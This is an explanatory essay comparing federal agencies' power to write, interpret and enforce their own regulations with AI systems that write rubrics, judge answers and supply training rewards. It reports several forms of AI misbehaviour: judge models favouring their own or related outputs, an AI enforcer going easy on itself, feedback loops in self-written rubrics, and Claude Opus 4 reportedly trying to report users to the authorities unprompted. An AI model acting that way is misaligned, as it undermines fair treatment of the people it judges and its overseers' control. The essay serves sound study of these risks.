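# Dangers of Letting One AI System Write the Rules It Also Enforces

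## Background: writing, interpreting and enforcing a rule

An AI system can write a general rule, decide what the rule requires in a particular case, and then penalise whoever broke it. This arrangement is new for machines, but governments have long used it. Federal agencies in the United States both write and interpret regulations, and for decades few lawyers objected. Kovvali's *Context-Specific Seminole Rock Reform* traces the shift in opinion to a 1996 article by the law professor John Manning, who argued that an agency with both powers combines lawmaking with legal interpretation. Several Supreme Court justices and members of Congress later took up the argument. The debate is a useful guide to the AI case, but the comparison is imperfect because an agency answers to courts and to Congress, while an AI system may answer only to the company that runs it.

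### Three jobs

A rule here means a general written instruction for settling many future cases. Someone has to write it, someone has to interpret it by deciding what its words require in a particular case, and someone has to enforce it by applying it to the case and attaching a consequence. The consequence might be a penalty, a refusal or, for an AI model in training, a higher or lower reward.

Suppose an online marketplace has an AI draft its policy for sellers, including the rule "sellers must answer complaints within a reasonable time". Some months later, the same AI reviews the complaint logs and suspends sellers for breaking that rule. One of them received a complaint at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The seller's system sent an automatic acknowledgement at once, and a person replied at noon on Monday, 66 hours after the complaint. Whether the seller complied depends on three questions the policy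 leaves open: whether the automatic message counts as an answer, whether weekend hours count, and whether 66 hours is reasonable.

Interpretation can affect much more than odd cases at the edges of a rule. Suppose that of 1,000 sellers, 400 always reply within a day, 500 take between one and three days, and 100 take longer. If the AI reads "a reasonable time" as three days, it suspends 100 sellers. If it reads the phrase as one day, it suspends 600. The rule's text is the same in both cases, so whether the other 500 sellers are suspended depends on how the AI interprets it.

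Real regulations have the same problem. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about how far courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of ambiguous rules in a part of her opinion that three other justices joined. Airport security rules require travellers to carry liquids, gels and aerosols in small containers inside a clear plastic bag, but it is unclear whether that covers a jar of truffle pâté. A disability regulation requires stadiums to give wheelchair users lines of sight "comparable" to other people's, but it is unclear whether that means a view over spectators who stand up. Mining employers must report an occupational disease within two weeks of a diagnosis, but it is unclear how cloudy a chest X-ray must be to count as a diagnosis. Kagan attributed some ambiguity to careless drafting, but she thought it often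 reflects the limits of language and foresight. If so, better drafting would reduce the interpreter's power but not eliminate it.

### How a US agency does all three

Congress often leaves the details of a programme to an agency with technical staff, and a valid regulation from that agency binds the public much as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the procedure the agency must usually follow, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone interested may then send comments, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review them, and it publishes its responses with the final regulation and a short statement of the regulation's basis and purpose. The regulation usually takes effect at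 least 30 days later. A White House office also reviews drafts of significant regulations. Amending or repealing a regulation generally requires the same steps.

Most of this procedure does not apply to guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the procedure, exempts interpretative rules and general statements of policy (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). An agency may therefore announce how it reads its own regulation without first seeking public comment. If the marketplace were a federal agency, it would need a round of notice and comment to replace "a reasonable time" with "24 hours". It might need only an afternoon to announce that it reads "a reasonable time" as 24 hours, though a suspended seller could argue in court that such an exact number amounts to a new rule.

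The agency can then enforce the rule it has written and interpreted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, agencies bring enforcement actions against people who violate regulations, and they also conduct adjudications, in which the agency itself decides individual cases. A person whom the agency has harmed can often take the matter to a federal court. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), the court must determine the meaning of the terms of an agency's action and must set the action aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. But the challenger generally needs a concrete injury and a final decision to challenge, and courts cannot review some agency choices at all.

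Auer deference is the doctrine that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. It goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), in which a wartime price-control office sued a company under the office's own regulation. The Court gave the office's reading "controlling weight" unless it was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the text, so some lawyers call the doctrine Seminole Rock deference. The newer name comes from *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), in which the Court let the Secretary of Labor settle what "subject to" meant in the Secretary's own overtime regulation, even though the Secretary gave that reading in a legal brief.

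The doctrine is convenient because it spares an agency a formal amendment for every slight adjustment, as Walters points out in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*. Its drawback, as Gorsuch (2019) observed in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, is that it affects the outcome only when a judge thinks the agency's reading is not the best one. The Court has since narrowed the doctrine without abolishing it.

The Act covers authorities of the US government, so it does not apply to a private marketplace. The marketplace's sellers get notice, a chance to comment or an independent interpretation of the rule only if the company, a contract or some other law provides them.

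### The same jobs in an AI system

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to input. Developers usually then train it by reward. The model produces answers, a scoring process grades them, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model, a language model used to check whether an output meets a rule or a rubric. A rubric is a written list of scoring criteria, which for replies to complaints might include "names the order" and "offers a remedy". A model's constitution is a broader set of written principles that a developer uses to train and guide the model.

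The AI company Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, a method of training a model from such a document. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) interprets the method as a small legal system. People write the principles. A model answers harmful requests, a separate copy criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. The model trained on these revisions then produces pairs of answers, and a judge, which may be the same model, picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices supply the reward for further training. In this interpretation, drafting the principles corresponds to legislation, criticising and choosing answers to adjudication, and adjusting the model to enforcement.

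People still write the principles in that scheme. A model that also drafted them would be writing, interpreting and enforcing the rules, and it would start with fewer records than an agency does. Later readers of a principle have only its words. As He and colleagues note, the method produces nothing like a legislative history, the record of debate and explanation that helps a court work out what an ambiguous law was for.

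A model can change how it applies a rule even when the wording stays the same. In one demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow harm through inaction. A couple wanted to ride to the lobby during what another passenger had described as a lockdown against a deadly virus. The model closed the doors to keep them inside. After the researchers said that some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good.

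The same researchers also measured disagreement between models. They rewrote 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models as flat requirements and asked five other language models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on universal equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A single dissenting model counted as disagreement, and the original principles were instructions for choosing the better of two answers, which is easier than deciding whether one answer meets an absolute requirement. Still, for many of these rules, the verdict would often depend on which model was the judge.

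### Three suspected dangers

The first suspicion is that the AI made the rule vague to benefit itself. The marketplace's AI wrote "within a reasonable time" when it could have written "within 48 hours", and so kept the power to decide later what counts as reasonable. Administrative lawyers call this self-delegation when agencies do it, though scholars dispute whether they do. An AI might gain the same discretion without planning to, simply because the model tends to write loosely worded rules.

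A separate worry is that the AI may be lenient towards itself. Suppose the marketplace also sells its own goods and the same AI answers complaints about them. It might take four days to reply and judge that reasonable, yet suspend outside sellers who take three. The nearest effect researchers can measure is self-preference bias, a judge model's tendency to mark its own outputs more favourably than they deserve, compared with the outputs of other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even where judges scored answers against objective rubrics.

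Enforcement can also drift, meaning that the way a rule is applied changes gradually without any announced change to the rule. For example, the AI might suspend sellers after five days of silence in January but after only two by June, while the policy sellers can read stays the same. When an agency publishes new guidance, critics can at least compare it with the old version. If the AI keeps no record of how it interpreted the rule, or the company has since installed a newer model, nobody may be able to establish when or why the interpretation changed.

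These dangers can occur separately, which matters for the choice of remedy. A 48-hour limit on replies leaves little room for ambiguity or drift, but a biased judge can still overlook its own late replies. Vagueness can also remain a problem when the judge applies the rule to everyone alike.

### What counts as one system

Being "one AI system" is a matter of degree. In the closest case, the same model drafts the rule and applies it in one continuous run, so it can still see its drafting notes. The next closest case is two copies of one model, which are identical internally, though the enforcing copy may see only the finished text. Two models of one family, such as a larger and a smaller model from the same developer, typically share much of their design and training data. In the loosest case, a single operator uses different models for the different jobs, perhaps from rival developers.

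Using more distantly related models seems to help, at least with bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 each write answers for training a small "student" model, and then had judge models compare the two students. Their score measures how far a judge favours the student related to it. If the related judge prefers a student in 60% of comparisons and the other judge prefers it in 40%, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this figure over the two students.

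When the judge was the same model that wrote the training answers, the score was 23.6%. Judging took place separately from writing, so this figure applies to the case of two copies. The score fell to 8.9% for judges from the same series and to 2.8% for older judges from a different series of the same family. However, using a model with a different name does not guarantee a much lower score. When the training answers came from a model that had learned from the judge's outputs, the score was between 19% and 22%, almost as high as for the same model.

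These results come from one pairing of 2024 models, and another pairing, GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3.3, produced almost no bias. The experiment also measured favour towards students, which is quite different from favour towards one's own rules or conduct. Newer evidence on families is less reassuring. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied models that ranked medical answers and found that they favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. However, the family figure includes each model's judgement of itself, so it cannot show how much a model favours answers from other models in its family.

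No score of this kind measures the loosest sense of "one system", in which two models share an operator. Models from rival developers may have little in common, but the operator chooses both, writes their instructions, and can replace an enforcer whose suspensions cost too much revenue. A federal agency is one system in roughly this sense. Critics of Auer deference treat the agency as a single author, even though the officials who draft a regulation aren't necessarily the ones who sue under it.

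## Where AI systems write rules and then apply them

Model training comes closest to giving all three jobs to one AI system. A language model can write the criteria for an answer and then score the answer against them, and the score serves as the reward. Government agencies have begun to draft regulations with AI, but people still approve the text, and no agency described below is known to enforce a rule with the same AI that drafted it. Developers' documents for their own models and the moderation of online content fall between these two cases.

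### People write, the model interprets

Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles for the original Constitutional AI in 2022 rather than having a model write them, and He and colleagues describe the result as an ad hoc list. Under one principle, the model had to prefer the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Under another, it had to prefer the response that was less risky for humanity in the long run.

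Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's locked shed. The process starts with a model that developers have trained to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, so it explains how to force the lock. The cycle of criticism and revision then runs a fixed number of times, each with a new random principle. The first criticism might use the principle about the wise and friendly person, and the next might use the one about toxic or racist language. The developers then train on the revised answers and mix in ordinary helpful requests to keep the model useful. Later, when the judge chooses between pairs of answers, it also uses one random principle for each pair.

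This scheme gives the model a lot of freedom to interpret its instructions. If told to minimise harm, it might count only physical injury in one conversation and include hurt feelings or a damaged reputation in the next. The method also has no step for checking whether a principle applies to the request. A principle about racism is irrelevant to a question about a shed, but the critic has to use it if that principle is selected.

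He and colleagues suggest that loose principles may have affected how a real model behaved. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", although the company had not explicitly told it to. A model could do this if it took "less risky for humanity" as a reason to act against an individual user. He and colleagues admit that it is hard to establish that the principles caused the behavior, so the case is better taken as an illustration of the danger than as evidence for it.

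People outside the developer can write the principles. For the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults what an AI's principles should be. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes, and the statements with enough agreement went into a "public constitution". Some proposals conflicted. One was for AI to accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was against training it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Before a model could train on the statements, someone also had to reword them as instructions of the form "choose the response that is more X". Whoever did this had some influence over the rules, and the model still interpreted the finished instructions.

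### The model writes the criteria too

A constitution has to cover every request, so its wording is general. A rubric can be much more specific, and a model can write a new one for each request in seconds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two as the same kind of object at different stages. A constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the request, and a rubric does so afterwards.

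The reward for an answer can be a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is the answer's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, and the model writes three criteria for a good reply: it names the order (weight 1), gives a new delivery date (weight 2) and offers a remedy (weight 3). A reply that names the order and offers a refund, but gives no date, scores 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. A reply that names the order and gives a date, but offers no remedy, scores 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so training would favour the reply with the refund. If the model had swapped the weights for the date and the remedy, the scores would be 3 and 4, and training would favour the reply with the date.

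The writer of the rubric can determine which answer wins before anyone judges them. The judge still has some discretion, for example over whether "we'll make it right" counts as offering a remedy. In Shan and Shao's scheme, a rubric generator writes the rubric and an evaluator scores answers against it. Another step combines the scores into feedback for training the model. The evaluator can be a language model or an ordinary program that checks facts or calculations. How far these jobs are combined depends on which of them a developer gives to the same model.

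In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek combined rule-writing and scoring in one reward model, a model that scores answers. It first writes principles suited to the request, then uses them to criticise and score each answer. It can repeat this several times for the same request and add up the scores, which reduces the influence of any one odd set of principles. The model interprets its own rules moments after writing them, with the text still in its context. However, DeepSeek trained it on comparisons where the better answer was already known. Principles that led to the wrong answer counted against it, so training encouraged it to write good ones.

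Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the same year, both produced answers and judged them. The model compared its own answers in pairs, using rubrics, and the results served as rewards on tasks without a single correct answer, such as creative writing. K2 was grading itself largely by other people's rules, because Moonshot supplied the rubrics, including some that its data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The company also kept updating the model's judging with results from tasks whose answers it could check.

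Some newer methods also revise the criteria during training. In EvoLM, which Shan and Shao describe, the system learns to write rubrics that help a judge tell better answers from worse ones. Suppose the judge gives the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.4 under one rubric, but 0.8 and 0.7 under another. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.1, so the system learns to write rubrics more like the first. Training changes the rubrics and the model but not the judge, which is "frozen". In another method, RLCER, the model proposes criteria for scoring the steps of its own reasoning.

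Developers like these methods because a model can keep improving without new human labels. Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubrics and the model together risks feedback loops, in which each adapts to the other's faults.

Unlike an agency, which mostly writes rules for other people, a model that writes rubrics for its own training is governed by them, and whatever it rewards becomes part of how it behaves later. This arrangement has no equivalent of the suspended seller, who at least has a reason to complain. The main protection is an outside test of the results, like DeepSeek's known comparisons or Moonshot's checkable tasks. Such tests are easy to find in mathematics and programming, but much harder for questions of tone or ethics.

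### A constitution that its subject helped to draft

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a long explanatory document, unlike the 2022 list. Anthropic accepts that parts of it may be unclear or even contradictory, and asks Claude to resolve those cases by choosing the interpretation that makes the document most coherent. Claude should judge this from the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and its own understanding of what the company broadly intends. Later readers can now see the reasons for a principle as well as its words, which supplies some of the history that He and colleagues found missing from the earlier method. The approach also gives Claude considerable power as an interpreter, because deciding which interpretation is "most coherent" requires judgement.

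In the constitution's acknowledgements, Anthropic credits several Claude models with comments on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text for the human authors. Anthropic also uses Claude to produce training examples from the constitution and to rank possible responses by how well they fit it.

How worrying this is depends on how much the human authors changed. Anthropic's staff decided on the final text and run the training, so the company could reject any wording that seemed to serve the model. Any model later trained on the finished text was also a different model from those that helped draft it. In the previous section's terms, this is a case of one family and one operator, not a single model in one continuous run. But a company would need to keep the drafts and compare them with the final version to learn whether a model's drafting had left that model useful discretion.

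### Drafting in government

The US Department of Transportation has perhaps the most ambitious plans of any American agency for writing rules with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter entered an audience member's suggested topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens notice and comment. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

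The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration.

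Whether the AI is really the author of such a rule depends on what people do with the draft. The Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate the results when AI contributes to a final document. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, explains why that may not be enough. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule agrees with one court decision, but checking that it agrees with every relevant decision could take as much work as doing the research from scratch. Ascher argues that agencies should not use model output that they cannot feasibly check, and should generate only as much text as staff have time to review. A department that produces drafts in 20 minutes could quickly exceed that limit.

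The reviewers may also leave few records. Under the same policy, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must move anything that counts as an official record to a proper archive. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives has also advised agencies that record-keeping rules don't cover AI use for "personal convenience". If a model suggests "promptly" where an employee had asked for "within 48 hours", and nobody saves the exchange as a record, it may be impossible a week later to find out which of them proposed the vaguer word.

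A tool called SweetREX would take over more of the process. It came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that it could pick out regulations to remove, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of public comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would decide how much human approval to require. The tool would have to judge whether regulations are lawful in order to pick them out, so it would interpret statutes as well as write rules.

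Accounts differ on how much anyone has used the tool. According to James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, DOGE had it review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and reportedly used it to write all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They add that staff who disagreed with the tool had to justify themselves in writing. Skerry, who writes for the advocacy group Public Citizen, considers it unclear whether DOGE used the tool at all, and notes that the housing department has not commented. A later contributor to Notice & Comment points out that DOGE has since disbanded. If Goodwin and Salem are right about the written justifications, that requirement is the most important detail, because it makes agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing, and the employee who signs a draft may have decided little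 of what it says.

As far as public reports show, more agencies use AI to sort comments than to draft rules. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to group comments and detect their sentiment. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* recounts that the White House budget office has explored sorting comments by topic. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the rescission documents.

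Sorting public comments matters because they are one of the few ways outsiders can object to a rule before it takes effect. If one model drafts a proposal and then summarises the objections, it influences which objections officials notice. SweetREX is designed to do both. AI may also write the comments. Skerry mentions an air-pollution authority in Southern California that rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

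The Department of Transportation writes, interprets and enforces its own regulations, and AI could in principle assist with each of these jobs. Its *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) sets out how it must write regulations, issue guidance and bring enforcement actions. For example, lawyers must review every guidance document. The people and companies that the department regulates can invoke the procedures' protections in the department's own proceedings.

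The Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* includes both AI-assisted rulemaking, with an analyser for public comments, and automated monitoring of hazards and compliance. It lists the monitoring under computer vision, which interprets images, and the work on regulations and comments under language processing, so these look like separate systems owned by the same department. Nothing in the document indicates that the model that drafts a safety rule would also decide whether a railway had broken it.

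That could change. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Ubert, an official at the department's transit agency, predicted that people would eventually only supervise "AI-to-AI interactions", ProPublica reported. If one AI drafted rules and another enforced them, the officials overseeing both would need to understand how each interpreted the text.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The government wants the AI system to link legislation with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments. An AI that proposes changes based on how a law works in practice would influence the next version in a way that an ordinary drafting tool does not. The announcement did not give the AI the job of deciding cases.

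In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) imagined going much further by making the algorithm itself the rule. In one of their examples, a pollution law for factories would adopt a learning algorithm instead of a fixed limit, and the algorithm would keep adjusting the limit in response to how companies and their customers behave. The same calculation would then both set a new limit and determine what the rule currently requires.

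This might reduce self-delegation. To build such an algorithm, officials have to define a cost function, the measure of error that training is meant to minimize. Cuéllar and Huq think this would force officials to state their goals and trade-offs precisely. They also think legislators could use the algorithm to leave regulators less discretion later. But someone would still have to choose the goals and the data, and those choices would come earlier and might be harder for the public to see. Legislators would also have to trust the programmers. The factory example is hypothetical. A factory owner would probably find a changing target harder to plan for than a vague one.

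### Moderation policies

In August 2023, OpenAI described how GPT-4 could help revise the content moderation policies it applies. An expert writes a policy and labels a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the expert's answers. Where the labels differ, the expert asks GPT-4 for its reasons, looks for ambiguity in the policy and clarifies the wording. They repeat this process until the expert is satisfied. GPT-4, or a smaller model trained on its labels, can then apply the policy to large amounts of content.

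For example, the expert might test a policy against "advice on stealing vehicles" with the question "how do I hot-wire a car in my video game?" If GPT-4 marks the question as a violation and the expert doesn't, the expert might add an exception for fiction and games. The human decides what the policy should achieve, but the model's misunderstandings determine which sentences need rewriting. The final wording suits the model that enforces it, which helps consistency, but this procedure doesn't test whether the wording is clear to users.

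He and colleagues tried something similar with a group of models, revising ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement among the models' interpretations. This made judgements significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. Using a group should make the wording depend less on any one model's tendencies, although the models can still arrive at the same bad interpretation.

### The settings compared

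The table orders settings roughly by how closely they combine writing, interpreting and enforcing rules, with the closest first. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle, where some settings combine writing with interpretation and others combine interpretation with enforcement.

| Setting | Who writes | Who interprets | Who enforces | How far one system does all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
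| Regulation by algorithm (hypothetical) | Officials set the goal; the algorithm sets each new requirement | The algorithm | The algorithm or the agency | Almost completely, once it is running |
| Rubrics that change during training | A model | A judge model, frozen in EvoLM | Training, using the judge's scores | Closely, within one training process |
| DeepSeek's reward model (2025) | The model, for each request | The same model | Training, if developers use its scores as rewards | Writing and interpretation in one run |
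| Claude's constitution (2026) | Anthropic's staff, with some first drafts by Claude models | Claude | Training, partly on Claude's rankings | One model family has a part in each job; the company decides the text |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | K2 | Training, using K2's comparisons of its own answers | Interpretation and enforcement |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | People | The model and its copies | Training, using the model's choices | Interpretation and enforcement |
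| Moderation with GPT-4 (2023) | Experts, after seeing GPT-4's reasons | GPT-4 | The company, using the model's labels | The model applies the policy and influences its wording |
| SweetREX (extent of use disputed) | The tool, with as much human approval as the agency chooses | The tool interprets statutes; agencies and courts interpret the final rule | Agency staff | Drafting and some interpretation |
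| US Department of Transportation (2026) | Gemini drafts and staff approve | Staff | Staff, with automated monitoring planned | One operator, apparently with separate systems |

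## Why an author might leave a rule vague, and what agencies did

In most of these settings, a rule's author can choose how much to settle in the text and how much to leave for later. People find vague rules harder to follow, but critics of Auer deference argue that an author who will also interpret the rule has a reason to leave it vague anyway, since the author gets to answer every question the text leaves open. The critics were thinking of federal agencies, whose regulations go back decades, so researchers can check whether agencies behaved as the argument predicts.

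### The self-delegation argument

Manning's argument starts from a contrast with Congress. At the time, courts also deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. When Congress wrote a vague statute, an agency got to decide what it meant, and Congress could take that decision back only by passing another law. Congress therefore had a reason to be clear about anything it cared about. An agency that wrote a vague regulation kept the power to decide what it meant. In a passage that Walters quotes, Manning wrote that such an agency is "secure in the knowledge that it can insist upon an unobvious interpretation", as long as the interpretation isn't plainly wrong.

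An agency can also write a rule vaguely so that its later interpretation is less likely to be plainly wrong, because the court checks the interpretation against the agency's own text. "Within a reasonable time" could mean 24 hours or 48, while "within 48 hours" rules out a 24-hour limit. Walters describes how critics might go further and argue that an agency could restate a statute in vague terms, interpret those terms, and arrive at a policy that the statute would not have supported directly.

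The argument reached the Supreme Court through Justice Antonin Scalia, who had written the *Auer* opinion. In *Talk America v. Michigan Bell*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) considered whether established telephone companies must lease certain existing connections to their competitors at cost-based prices. The Federal Communications Commission read its own regulations as requiring this, and conceded that the reading was new. The Court deferred to the Commission. Scalia agreed with the result because he thought the Commission's reading was the fairest one even without deference, but he added that he had become "increasingly doubtful" of the doctrine. He argued that deferring to an agency on its own regulations encourages it to write vague rules, which leave it "the power, in future adjudications, to do what it pleases" and deprive people of the notice and predictability that rules are supposed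 to give them. He thought deference on statutes doesn't tempt Congress in the same way, because Congress gives up power when it writes a vague statute.

Scalia conceded that the doctrine had advantages. It makes a judge's job much easier. Courts that defer also usually uphold the agency without contradicting each other, so everyone knows what a regulation means once the agency has interpreted it.

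Two years later, in *Decker v. Northwest Environmental Defense Center*, Scalia voted to overturn the doctrine. Marisam, in *Constitutional Self-Interpretation*, quotes Scalia's view that the powers to write and to interpret a law "cannot rest in the same hands". In the same opinion, Scalia complained that agencies have an incentive "to speak vaguely and broadly" so that they can later issue a "clarification" with retroactive effect. The retroactive effect makes this worse than an ordinary change of policy. The marketplace seller who took 66 hours to reply would learn only after the suspension that the limit was 48 hours.

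Justice Clarence Thomas made this point before Scalia did. Cass (2018), in *Auer Deference*, cites a 1994 dissent, two years before Manning's article, in which Thomas wrote that issuing vague regulations "maximizes agency power". Thomas argued that the agency can then make law by deciding cases, which is less trouble than another round of notice and comment.

### The restroom rule

Walters illustrates the argument with a dispute over school restrooms. Title IX is a federal law against sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. A Department of Education regulation under it, which Walters dates to 2000, lets schools provide separate toilets, locker rooms and showers for each sex if the facilities are comparable, but doesn't mention transgender students. In a January 2015 letter, the Department announced that schools separating students by sex must treat transgender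 students according to their gender identity. In 2016 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, deferred to the letter, partly because the regulation didn't address the question. The school district had to let a transgender boy use the boys' restroom.

The Department settled a contested national question by letter, without public comment. If the regulation had stated how schools should treat transgender students, a letter taking a different view might have been plainly inconsistent with the text, and the Department could have needed notice and comment to adopt that view.

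However, the Department did not keep what it had gained. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the Trump administration withdrew the guidance before the Court ruled, and in March 2017 the Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit. Because the policy had been adopted by letter, the next administration could drop it just as easily. There is also no sign that the drafters left transgender students out on purpose, a question that Walters leaves open. The case shows that an open text can give its author power later, but it is much weaker evidence that authors leave texts open in order to gain that power.

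### What vagueness costs and saves

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose a precise rule takes an agency 6 units of effort to draft, because staff have to foresee hard cases and agree on the answers. Each later change takes 8 units, because it requires another round of notice and comment. A vague rule takes only 4 units to draft, but it causes disputes that take another 5. The agency can change what the vague rule means by writing a letter, which takes 1 unit, plus 8 more if a court rejects the new reading.

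Let n be the number of changes the agency expects to make, and p the chance that a court upholds each new reading. The precise rule then costs 6 + 8n in total, and the vague rule costs 9 + n(1 + 8(1 − p)).

| Expected changes | Precise rule | Vague rule, if courts always uphold the new reading | Vague rule, if they never do | Vagueness pays if courts uphold more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 | It never pays |
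| 1 | 14 | 10 | 18 | 50% of new readings |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | 27 | 31% |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 36 | 25% |

If the agency expects no changes, it should write the precise rule. If it expects one change, a vague rule makes sense only if the new reading has a better than even chance in court. The more changes the agency expects, the lower the chance of winning it needs to justify a vague rule.

Courts did uphold agencies more often than that. Walters cites one study in which the government won 76% of a set of lower-court cases, and another in which it won 74% of the appeals in which a court invoked the doctrine between 1993 and 2013. At 75%, a vague rule with one change costs 12, against 14 for the precise rule. The saving disappears if the agency thinks a change is unlikely. At the same success rate, it needs to expect at least 0.6 changes, or roughly a 60% chance of needing one, before vagueness breaks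 even. (The limits that the Court set in *Kisor* presumably lower p.)

It is realistic to assume that amending a rule takes much more time and effort than writing a letter. According to figures Walters cites for ten agencies, a completed rulemaking took an average of 244 days at the Department of Commerce and 761 days at the Department of Health and Human Services. An agency can in principle issue guidance within days.

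### Replies to the argument

Manning knew that agencies also have reasons to write clearly. Walters reports that Manning's list included lower enforcement costs, better control by senior officials over their staff, and the chance to bind later administrations. Manning still thought the temptation to be vague was stronger.

Binding later administrations deserves more weight than it usually gets. The example treats the 8 units needed to amend a precise rule only as a drawback. But they also protect the rule for an official who expects the other party to win the next election, because opponents would need the same 8 units to change it. The restroom letter had no such protection.

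The law professors Sunstein and Vermeule accused the critics of a "sign fallacy", meaning that the critics had identified the direction of an effect and drawn a conclusion without asking about its size. The invented numbers show why direction alone isn't enough. Suppose an agency expects one change, and deference raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The cost of the vague rule falls from 14.8 to 13.2 units, below the precise rule's 14, so the agency switches to vagueness. If deference instead raises the chance from 55% to 75%, the vague rule's cost falls by the same 1.6 units, but it was already below the precise rule's, so the agency's choice doesn't change. Sunstein and Vermeule also refused to rely heavily on the reasons for clarity, because nobody had measured those either.

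The argument also covers fewer regulations than it appears to. *Seminole Rock and the Separation of Powers*, a note in a Harvard law journal, distinguishes statutes that impose duties directly from statutes that impose none until an agency writes a rule. The National Labor Relations Act imposes duties directly, and the board that enforces it went fifty years without issuing a significant substantive rule, deciding cases under the Act instead. A vague rule from the board could not have made employers less certain where they stood, because the board could already bring a case against them under the statute's own wording. By contrast, a section of the Securities Exchange Act forbids certain people to give a proxy, a permission to vote on someone's behalf, in breach of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. Until the Commission writes a rule there is nothing to breach, so a vague rule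 creates both the duty and the uncertainty about it.

The marketplace's policy resembles the proxy rules. Unless some other law requires sellers to answer complaints promptly, all of the AI's power over their response times comes from the text it wrote. The self-delegation argument therefore applies more fully to the marketplace than to many agencies.

The labour board's fifty years without rules also suggest that an agency can keep its discretion by writing no rules instead of vague ones. Aaron Nielson, whose work Walters discusses, warns that agencies might do this more often if courts stopped deferring to them. People would then have to infer the policy from one decision after another.

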